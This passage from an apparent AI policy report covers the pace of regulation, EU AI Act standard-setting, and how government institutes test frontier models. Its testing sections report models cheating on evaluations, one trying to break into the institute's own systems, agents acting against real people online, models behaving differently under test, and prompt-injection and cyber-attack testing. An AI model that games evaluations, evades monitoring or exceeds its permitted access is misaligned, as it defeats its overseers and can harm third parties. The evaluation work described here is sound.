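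| 18 months | A law whose main duties start a year and a half after it passes | 32 times | 5.7 times |
| 36 months | Slightly less than the EU took to pass the AI Act | About 1,000 times | 32 times |

The European examples show the harm that delays of that length would do now, when AI is developing faster than it was while the EU was drafting the Act.

During an 18-month wait, the horizon would double five times, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. Lawmakers would have written the rule for models that could do three or four days' work. During a 30-day review, the horizon would grow only from 27 hours to about 33. On this measure, a slow legislature is a much bigger problem than a short review before release.

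Small changes in the estimated doubling time make a large difference over 18 months. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That raises the growth in the horizon during an 18-month delay from a factor of about 33 to about 71. Progress could also slow down, and software tasks are only part of what matters. A model with 32 times the horizon may be more than 32 times as dangerous, if it has crossed some threshold such as breaking into defended networks unaided, or it may be hardly more dangerous at all.

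The same arithmetic changes the value of Bowen's tactics. Seventy approvals that take a week each, one after another, need 16 months even if nobody refuses, and the horizon would grow about 22-fold in that time. If each request had a 95 per cent chance of approval, three or four of the 70 would fail at the first attempt. Persisting with those would add about seven months if each refusal meant a two-month delay, and the horizon would grow nearly fourfold again. If the requests were instead packaged so that ten offices could decide at a time, the whole chain would take seven weeks and the horizon would grow about 1.4-fold. So when time is short, packaging looks much better than persistence, even though persistence gives the higher chance of success in the end.

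Some parts of a rule go out of date much faster than others. A duty to give testers access before a company's own staff start using a model should still make sense in five years, but a list of hacking tasks with a pass mark could be obsolete before the duty takes effect. A rule that depends on unfinished technical standards, as some of Europe's do, also has to wait for those standards. It seems sensible to put the lasting duties into law and find a quicker way to change the rest.

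### Quicker ways to make rules

*Emergency powers* let a minister or regulator act first and follow the ordinary procedure afterwards. For example, a law could allow a regulator to suspend a model for 14 days, with a court hearing before any extension. This is the fastest way to respond when a test or an incident report reveals a danger. But the power is easy to abuse. A government could suspend a model for giving answers that embarrassed it, and just before an election, two weeks might be long enough for its purpose. Emergency orders are also a poor way to set rules for developers in normal times.

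With a *capability trigger*, legislators pass a duty in advance, and it takes effect without another vote when a model reaches a set level. Choosing what to measure is difficult. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is fairly easy to check. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, 18 months after a model is trained at the threshold, a developer could match it with about a fifth of the computing power and stay well below the threshold.

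Legislators could tie the trigger to test results instead. Those are closer to what legislators care about, but tests may become too easy as models improve. Stelling and colleagues say AI needs more caution than older industries partly because a system might hide dangerous abilities. A law could use both measures and cover any model that reached either one.

*Delegated rule-making* means that the legislature sets the aim and an agency fills in the details. The European Commission, for example, can already change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. If an agency needs three months to update a test and a legislature needs 18, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 during the update instead of 32. The faster update helps only if the agency understands the models. Delegation also raises the risk of capture, because companies may have more influence over an agency than over a legislature,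 and voters less.

*Expiry dates* keep mistakes from lasting by default, because a rule ends unless somebody renews it. A rule with an expiry date is no quicker to make, but it may be easier to pass, since it is easier to agree to something for a year. However, a good rule can lapse because a legislature is deadlocked, and companies may decide to wait it out. Two years would be nearly seven doublings at the current rate, which is a long time to keep a bad threshold. It is also a short time to build an inspectorate, so a sensible law might let thresholds expire after a year and leave the agency and its powers in place.

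Delegated rules with triggers look like the best combination for routine requirements, with emergency powers in reserve for dangers that nobody foresaw. Relying on emergency powers alone would be a mistake, because officials who have never inspected a developer would have to make their hardest decision in a few days, without an agreed test.

### Reasons to go slowly

People who complain about slow regulation sometimes overlook the risks of regulating quickly. The Centre for Future Generations criticises the AI Act for taking more than three years, but it also warns that the Act may be premature and could tie institutions to a path that AI's development doesn't follow. It expects the Act to be difficult to amend. Both complaints can be correct, since the EU may have acted too late for the models it knew about and too early for the ones that followed.

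Rules are hard to undo partly because people adapt to them. Companies hire compliance staff, auditors build a business on the required checks, and officials defend the programme they run. Large developers may come to like a requirement that smaller rivals can't afford. A threshold chosen in a hurry can therefore long outlast the reason for it.

Multiple approvals also protect against bad ideas. The odds of success in Pressman and Wildavsky's model don't depend on whether a project deserves to succeed, so a chain that stops 97 per cent of good programmes would stop the same share of bad ones. In Oakland, $13 million was still unspent when the government gave up. If everyone had approved everything promptly, the airline might have had its hangar years earlier, but it would still have had no enforceable duty to hire the people the programme was for.

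Following a bad principle carefully can be worse than not following it at all. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. This has some logic, because one more dangerous model may add little risk when another is already on the market. But if every company followed the principle exactly, one company's lapse would lower the standard for the next, and safeguards would weaken across the whole industry.

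The speed of rulemaking should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily it could be reversed. A temporary duty to keep logs or report dangerous test results would do little harm if it turned out to be a mistake, and it would produce information that later rules will need. A permanent licensing system could shut out competitors or fix the wrong test in place for years, so it deserves longer debate. But with a doubling every 3.6 months, that debate can't go on indefinitely. A government could impose the reporting duty within weeks and use the reports to decide whether it needs licences at all.

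## How technical standards are written and used

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. It requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. Before a company can follow the rule, or an inspector enforce it, somebody has to turn "acceptable" into instructions for engineers. In Europe this is mainly the job of private standards organisations, whose work on AI is well over a year behind schedule.

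### From request to conformity check

The first European standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, took more than three years to go from request to legal effect. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the *quality management system* that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. A quality management system is the set of written procedures a company follows to develop, document and maintain its AI.

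The work began in May 2023, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies. The European Files lists the request's ten subjects: risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

The two associations gave the job to a joint committee called JTC 21, which they had set up in 2021. National bodies, such as Germany's DIN, appoint its experts, who write drafts in working groups. The European Commission described its role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Seven Commission officials observe the committee. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't write drafts or vote.

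When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment. Anyone may comment, though reading the draft can be expensive. DIN (2026) charged at least €173.40 for the draft on AI risk management, which was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. If they approve the standard, each must adopt it unaltered, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) notes for a draft on logging.

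At this point the standard has no special legal force. The Commission first assesses whether it reflects the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows this *harmonised standard* has a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission published the reference on 14 October. The presumption from EN 18286 covers only a company's quality management, so its product could still be inaccurate or easy to hack.

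The last step is the conformity check, which the provider must complete before selling the system. According to *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, providers usually do this check themselves, and the law requires an outside check only in very limited cases. So in most cases companies will check their own systems against standards that companies helped to write.

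### Who writes the standards and who pays

A company that wants a say in a standard joins a national standards body, pays the membership fee and asks for a place in the national delegation. A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an anonymous expert remembers a meeting in which people from seven countries, who all turned out to have the same line manager, voiced very similar opinions.

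Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 78 (55 per cent) represented companies or consultancies, 23 came from universities or think tanks, and 13 from civil society. In reply, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Two months before that survey began, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was in the majority. Neither count is very reliable, because the first depends on who mentions committee work on LinkedIn and the second on who fills in questionnaires. The "independents" may also include consultants, who don't have to name their clients.

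The EU tries to reduce this imbalance with grants averaging about €4.2 million a year in total to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. That money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to boilers. The grants do give these organisations some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

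Industry also has a good reason to help write standards, because few other people know how to build and test these systems. The Commission argues that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude every AI provider. This is a fair argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify secrecy. Participants in JTC 21 may not reveal who else was there or whom they work for, and the Commission says it has no record of the experts' employers. Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would not exclude anyone.

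CEN and CENELEC also earn money by selling standards, which gives them a reason to keep drafts out of public view. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only once it has published the reference to a standard, when it is too late to influence the text. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission in November, but asked it to improve transparency in how AI standards are made.

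### Checking procedures and checking results

EN 18286 is a *management standard*, which sets requirements for how an organisation works. The best-known management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects the faults it finds. It can then pay a certification firm to confirm this. Two companies can both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one sells a much more dangerous product than the other. A *performance standard* instead sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the company. For a face-recognition system, it might allow no more than one false match in 100,000 comparisons under stated lighting.

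The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act, because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". Such a management system is mainly meant to help an organisation meet its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people.

Europe's draft standard on risk management deals with the right kind of risk, but it doesn't set a limit. DIN's *AI Risk Management* explains that the draft specifies no acceptable levels of risk and that providers must set objective criteria for them. The draft therefore leaves companies to decide what "acceptable" means, a question legislators had left to the standards committee.

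Critics call this focus on process box-ticking. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could follow every prescribed step for finding bias in its data and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, conceded that focusing on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

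There are decent replies. A single standard for all sectors can hardly set the same error rate for hiring software and a power grid. Good procedures also leave records, which an investigator will need after an accident. And where nobody knows the right number, an invented one could be worse than none, because a company could stop looking for problems once it passed. These replies are convincing for a general standard that covers many industries, but much less so for a narrow group of products with similar dangers, where it should be possible to agree on a test.

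### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts that February, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each of them covered. After CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline, the Commission updated its request and gave them until August, which they also missed.

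In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the organisations would skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. This saves months, but a mistake that someone spots in a draft may still go into force. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus.

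The new target was the end of 2026. JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published documents include a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. But by October 2026 only EN 18286 gave a presumption of conformity, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament keeps up to date.

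The EU postponed the deadlines rather than make companies comply without standards. The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made this change and came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and law enforcement by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, by a year to 2 August 2028. The EU also postponed the deadlines because governments had been slow to set up national authorities and arrangements for conformity checks.

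ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had at first proposed starting the duties once the standards were available. Fixed dates seem wiser. If the duties start only when a committee finishes the standards, any member who does not want the law has a reason to prolong the discussion.

The new dates are still tight. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to publication in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would arrive around September 2027, about three months before companies have to comply. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time and has not fixed a law that demands too much. If the standards are not ready by the new dates, the Commission could publish guidance or write its own "common specifications", but in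 February 2026 it had no plans to write such specifications.

### The Code of Practice

None of these standards is meant specifically for frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for the AI Act's separate duties on general-purpose models. It refers companies to a Code of Practice instead.

Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office began work on the code in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025. They published three drafts and took comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil-society groups. The code took around ten months, compared with 41 months for EN 18286. It was faster partly because a small group wrote it and no national bodies had to vote.

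OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the chapters on transparency and copyright, companies with general-purpose models are asked to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk". A signatory has to write a safety framework and assess at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it is released.

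The code has more substance than the voluntary promises of 2023, but, like a management standard, it lets each company set its own risk levels. It also offers less legal protection than a harmonised standard. According to the Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, so following the code is merely good evidence of compliance. The main attraction for a company is probably that the AI Office, which enforces these duties, is already familiar with the code.

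### Guidance in the United States

American guidance is voluntary, and much of it is for people who test models. In March 2026 NIST described a draft on automated evaluations, which aims to make test results valid and reproducible. It also described companion documents on statistics and on monitoring models after release. CAISI has since published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. That draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

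NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards with what it calls "zero drafts". Its staff write a first draft with help from anyone who wants to contribute, then hand it to a standards organisation. Shrishak said that work in a European working group often starts without a draft, and companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. A public first draft would reduce that advantage. By March 2026, however, NIST had released only outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing and one on documenting models and data.

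Companies also write guidance together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it publishes reports on how its members test for dangerous abilities and manage the risks. Such reports can spread good methods quickly, because the people who write them have access to the models. But the forum can't compel anyone to follow its guidance, and its members would be setting limits for themselves.

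### Turning a principle into a requirement

The principle that "models must not access systems in unintended ways" doesn't specify which models it covers, whether reading a file counts as access, or whose intentions matter. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards helps identify what is missing. Under the checklist, a requirement should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objective. The version below and its numbers are illustrative.

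| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every model that can run commands or use a network, from the day the developer's own staff start using it. A new version or a new tool requires a new test. |
| Definition | Before each task, the operator lists the computers, accounts and data that the model may use. Any successful login, command or reading of data outside the list is a violation, even if it does no harm. |
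| Test conditions | 1,000 runs in a simulated company network with the usual safeguards on. In half of them, the model can't finish the task without leaving the list. In another 1,000 runs, attackers hide instructions in files and emails and adapt them to the model. |
| Threshold | No violations in the first set and at most five in the second. The model must also finish 80 per cent of the tasks that it can do within the list. |
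| Evidence | Network logs that the model can't alter, full transcripts, the exact model version and the safeguard settings, all kept for five years. |
| Owner | A named executive at the developer signs the results, an outside tester repeats a tenth of the runs, and the regulator decides whether the model passes. |

In a typical impossible task, the model needs a report from a colleague's server, and the password is in a folder it can read. The right response is to stop and ask. The 80 per cent rule is meant to keep a model from passing simply by refusing to do anything.

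Some of the conditions come from NIST's experience. CAISI, under its earlier name, built an imitation of Google's office software with thousands of realistic files to test whether attackers could hijack an AI agent. It found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, which is why the second set of runs needs live opponents. It also found that agents sometimes cheat on evaluations, so the logs have to come from the network.

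The threshold is harder to justify. Statistics can help determine how many clean runs are enough, but not how many violations to tolerate. Suppose that customers give the model a million tasks a day and that one in 10,000 contains a hidden attack. At the permitted rate of five violations in 1,000 attacks, the model would go outside its list about once every two days. That might be tolerable if the model could reach only office calendars, but not in a hospital. A committee full of AI companies is well qualified to design the simulated network, but a public authority should choose the threshold.

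Even this requirement needs a supporting management standard. An operator in a hurry could list every computer in the building, and the model could then use any of them without violating the requirement. Someone therefore has to check the procedures operators follow when they write their lists. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources, so the duties in the last row might have to go into the law or into a standard like EN 18286.

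### Keeping a standard up to date

A further objection is that AI testing is too immature to standardise. If a committee writes today's methods into a standard, companies may keep using them long after researchers have found better ones, because the law rewards the old methods. The timetable makes this a serious worry. When the Commission made its request in May 2023, hardly anyone was selling agents that could work on a computer for hours, and a test written then would have missed most of what the table above covers.

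Standards organisations reply that they can revise their work. JTC 21 has promised to start on new versions immediately after publication, but it has struggled to finish the first ones. Waiting for the science to mature is also a problem, because each company chooses its own test in the meantime.

In the example, most of the requirement could stay in a formal standard for years, but the tasks would need replacing every few months because models improve and developers could train on any task that became public. An evaluation institute could keep the tasks secret and publish only the method for creating them, although this makes it harder for a company to reproduce a result it disputes.

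Companies would also lose some legal certainty, because a model that passed in March could fail in June without having changed. The regulator could soften this by giving the developer of a released model a fixed period, perhaps three months, to pass the harder test or add safeguards.

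## How government institutes test AI models

From 10 to 13 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into a simulated company network. The model succeeded on every attempt, although the network, called Zero Energy, was the hardest the institute had built. A test like this depends on a long series of choices, starting with what to test. The institute only partly controls that choice, because it can test only what a company agrees to provide.

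### Agreeing on access

The institute and the company must agree on which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it, which safeguards are switched off, and who may publish the results. The version matters because the company may keep training the model after the testers finish. The kind of access largely determines what the testers can conclude.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
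|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can get from the model, and whether known tricks defeat its safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Safeguards off | Roughly how much harm the model could do in the hands of someone who got round its safeguards or stole it | How hard it is to get round them |
| Internal records | Whether the company released the version it tested, and how the model behaved when staff used it | Anything that nobody logged |
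| Staff interviews | How the company makes decisions, and which worries never reached a document | Whether the staff are right, or candid |

If a tester gets a working cyberattack out of a model through its public interface, customers can probably get one too. But if the model refuses, the tester learns only that it refuses, and almost nothing about whether it is able to produce an attack.

Switching off a model's safeguards helps testers measure its abilities, though some safeguards usually remain. Companies put filters around a model and also train it to refuse dangerous requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI, now called CAISSI, measured the abilities of several OpenAI and Anthropic models without the filters. It left the trained refusals in place, so a refusal could still have lowered a score.

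### Choosing a risk and building a test

"Is this model dangerous?" is too broad a question to test, so for Zero Energy, UK AISI asked whether a model, working alone, could find and exploit a way into a carefully designed company network with no planted vulnerabilities. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) sets out this question in its abstract.

UK AISI deliberately put weaknesses in its earlier test networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on one of these, the network of a small, weakly defended company, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A planted weakness makes a test easier than real hacking, because a real attacker may be looking for a weakness that isn't there.

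But if the testers leave it out and every model fails, they can't tell whether the models are weak or the network has no way in. Only a model's success would show that there is a way in, which would also make the other models' failures more informative.

The institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At the pace METR measured, models' time horizon grows about 2.6-fold in that time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said of the network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

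Answers to public tests can leak into training data, so CAISI keeps some of its tests private. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 75 per cent on a public test of software repair, only six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, it scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Leaked answers may partly explain why the gap was smaller on the public test. But that test is also fairly easy for today's models, so it may not separate them well.

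### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may only have lacked time, tools or a good prompt. Evaluators call the effort to rule out the second explanation *elicitation*. When CAISI tested Z.ai's model GLM-5.2, it found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without formatting instructions that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also reproduced two of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up properly.

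Time limits can matter much more. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. If the institute had stopped every run after ten hours, at least half of the successes would have become failures, and its report would have made the model seem much less dangerous. Patient attackers have no such limit, so a tester who wants to know the worst case should allow plenty of time and money. Hints are different, because success that depends on an expert's hint doesn't show that the model could help a beginner.

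### Running the test

Models can also score too well by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. In these cyber tests, a model has to hack within set limits to find a hidden string of characters. Some models looked up solutions on the internet or attacked systems outside the task. Staff had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

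AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes any measure of ability, and for this study it also used an AI monitor that flags suspicious steps. Asking the model afterwards doesn't work well, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the institute could not study that reasoning properly because it lacked full access. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has affected a published result, but it warns that fast release schedules may leave outside testers too little time for such checks.

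Testers must also prevent their tests from harming other people. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs live. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. Stricter controls make the tests safer, but they may make a model look less capable than it would be if a criminal used it.

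### What the December result supports

UK AISI published the results of Zero Energy on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would hardly change the conclusion. The two newer models also formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, an approach the institute had not seen on its networks before.

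Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was monitoring or defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. This error matters because the test was meant to show whether a model could get in without being left an easy route. A rerun without the error would show how much it helped. But real companies make setup errors too, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that Zero Energy was not an easy target.

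The institute says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence on the second criterion but much weaker evidence on the first, because one simulated network can't represent many real systems.

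The test shows that the models can break into at least one hardened but unmonitored network on their own, and that repeated attempts are cheap. It doesn't show whether a ChatGPT customer could do the same, because the public version has its safeguards on. Finding that out would require a separate evaluation in which testers attack the safeguards.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and launched it about two weeks before the report came out. The institute may well have shared its findings with the company before then. For everyone else, the report was a warning about a model already on the market, and the NCSC used it to tell organisations to reassess their defences at once.

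### American tests of Chinese models

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so CAISI downloaded it and tested it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. This also meant that Z.ai couldn't change the model during the test. But the results may not match how the model behaves in the service Z.ai runs for its customers, especially on safeguards.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of it on 17 July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber ability, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it earned 21 per cent of the available points, while GPT-5.5 earned 41 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent.

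GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten longer tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

That comparison was not quite equal, because the American models had their public filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service. This is probably still the right test for an open-weight model, because a criminal can download it and run it without those filters. A criminal can also remove the trained refusals, which CAISI did not do, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

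CAISI has also assessed a series of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July it worked with UK AISI on the tests reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 17 September it rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, cite this rating in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

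National bias is unlikely to explain why an American agency found Chinese models to be behind American ones, because other testers have reached similar results. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the institute's own narrow cyber tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

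These reports are more useful as a forecast than as grounds for withdrawing a model, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year, defenders have roughly that long to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability.

### The American order's classified test

Under Executive Order 14409, the American order of June 2026, a classified test of cyber ability determines which models the voluntary 30-day access period covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a summary from the law firm Skadden, describe how it should work:

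1. Government agencies develop the test and choose the score above which a model counts as "covered".
2. Before ruling on a model, the NSA director consults officials who include the national cyber director, the head of the White House science office and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
3. If the developer grants access, the government has to protect the company's secrets, including against its own insiders.
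4. The developer and the government together select the "trusted partners" who get the model before any wider release.

Other agencies prepare the defences. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can look for software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA helps local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get AI tools, which may include covered models, to defend their systems.

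The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, but Levi and colleagues warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage when they want government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. The pressure to take part may therefore be stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests, at least for companies that sell to the government.

Developers can't train on a classified benchmark, and attackers can't read it for ideas. But a company can't easily prepare for a test whose contents and pass mark are secret, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The wider framework, due at the start of August, might have answered some of their questions, but the administration did not publish it.

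UK AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 30-day access period leaves plenty of time to run a test, but far too little to build one like Zero Energy. The period's usefulness therefore depends mainly on what the agencies have ready before a model arrives.

### How much a clean result proves

UK AISI needed only a dozen runs to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do something dangerous, but testers need many more to show that a model rarely does.

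Suppose testers want to know how often a model obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email. Call each time it does so a failure, and let *p* be the chance of a failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

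Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The table gives the cost if each run were as long and expensive as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost at $168 a run | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | $2,000 | 185 hours |
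| 300 | 1% | $50,000 | 4,620 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 | 46,200 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $5 million | 462,000 hours |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for so few runs. To finish the last row in 30 days, testers would have to run about 640 copies of the model day and night. Staff costs are extra. At an hour per transcript, one person would need about 17 years to review 30,000 runs.

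A median is also a poor basis for a budget, since a few very long runs could push the average well above $168. But many safety tests are just a short question and a short answer, and running 30,000 of those costs very little. Expense is mainly a problem for long tasks, which agents increasingly do.

A single failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so testers who see one failure in 300 runs can rule out only rates above 1.6 per cent. They would need about 470 runs with no more than one failure to bring the bound back to 1 per cent. They should also fix the number of runs in advance, because testers who keep going until the figure looks good will make the model seem safer than it is.

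An imperfect monitor also raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If it catches only half of the failures, 300 runs with no detected failures give a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1.

This assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs on one simulated network are good evidence about that network. If the testers use ten networks, with 30 runs on each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the network, the test is closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and the bound would be about 26 per cent. NIST's guidance AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, which would at least make such assumptions visible.

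A further problem is that attackers don't choose their attacks at random. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, and none succeeded. But when CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them less well than the American closed models did. A thousand more runs with the public attacks would have tightened the bound on their success rate without revealing that weakness.

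The bound doesn't apply to ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Such a model could complete 30,000 test runs without a failure and still fail often in ordinary use, because the testers would have sampled only its test behaviour. More runs would not solve this, but testers can make their simulations more realistic or study records of the model's real work, where there is no test for it to recognise. The second method depends on monitors that detect when something goes wrong, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

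## How outside auditors check AI companies

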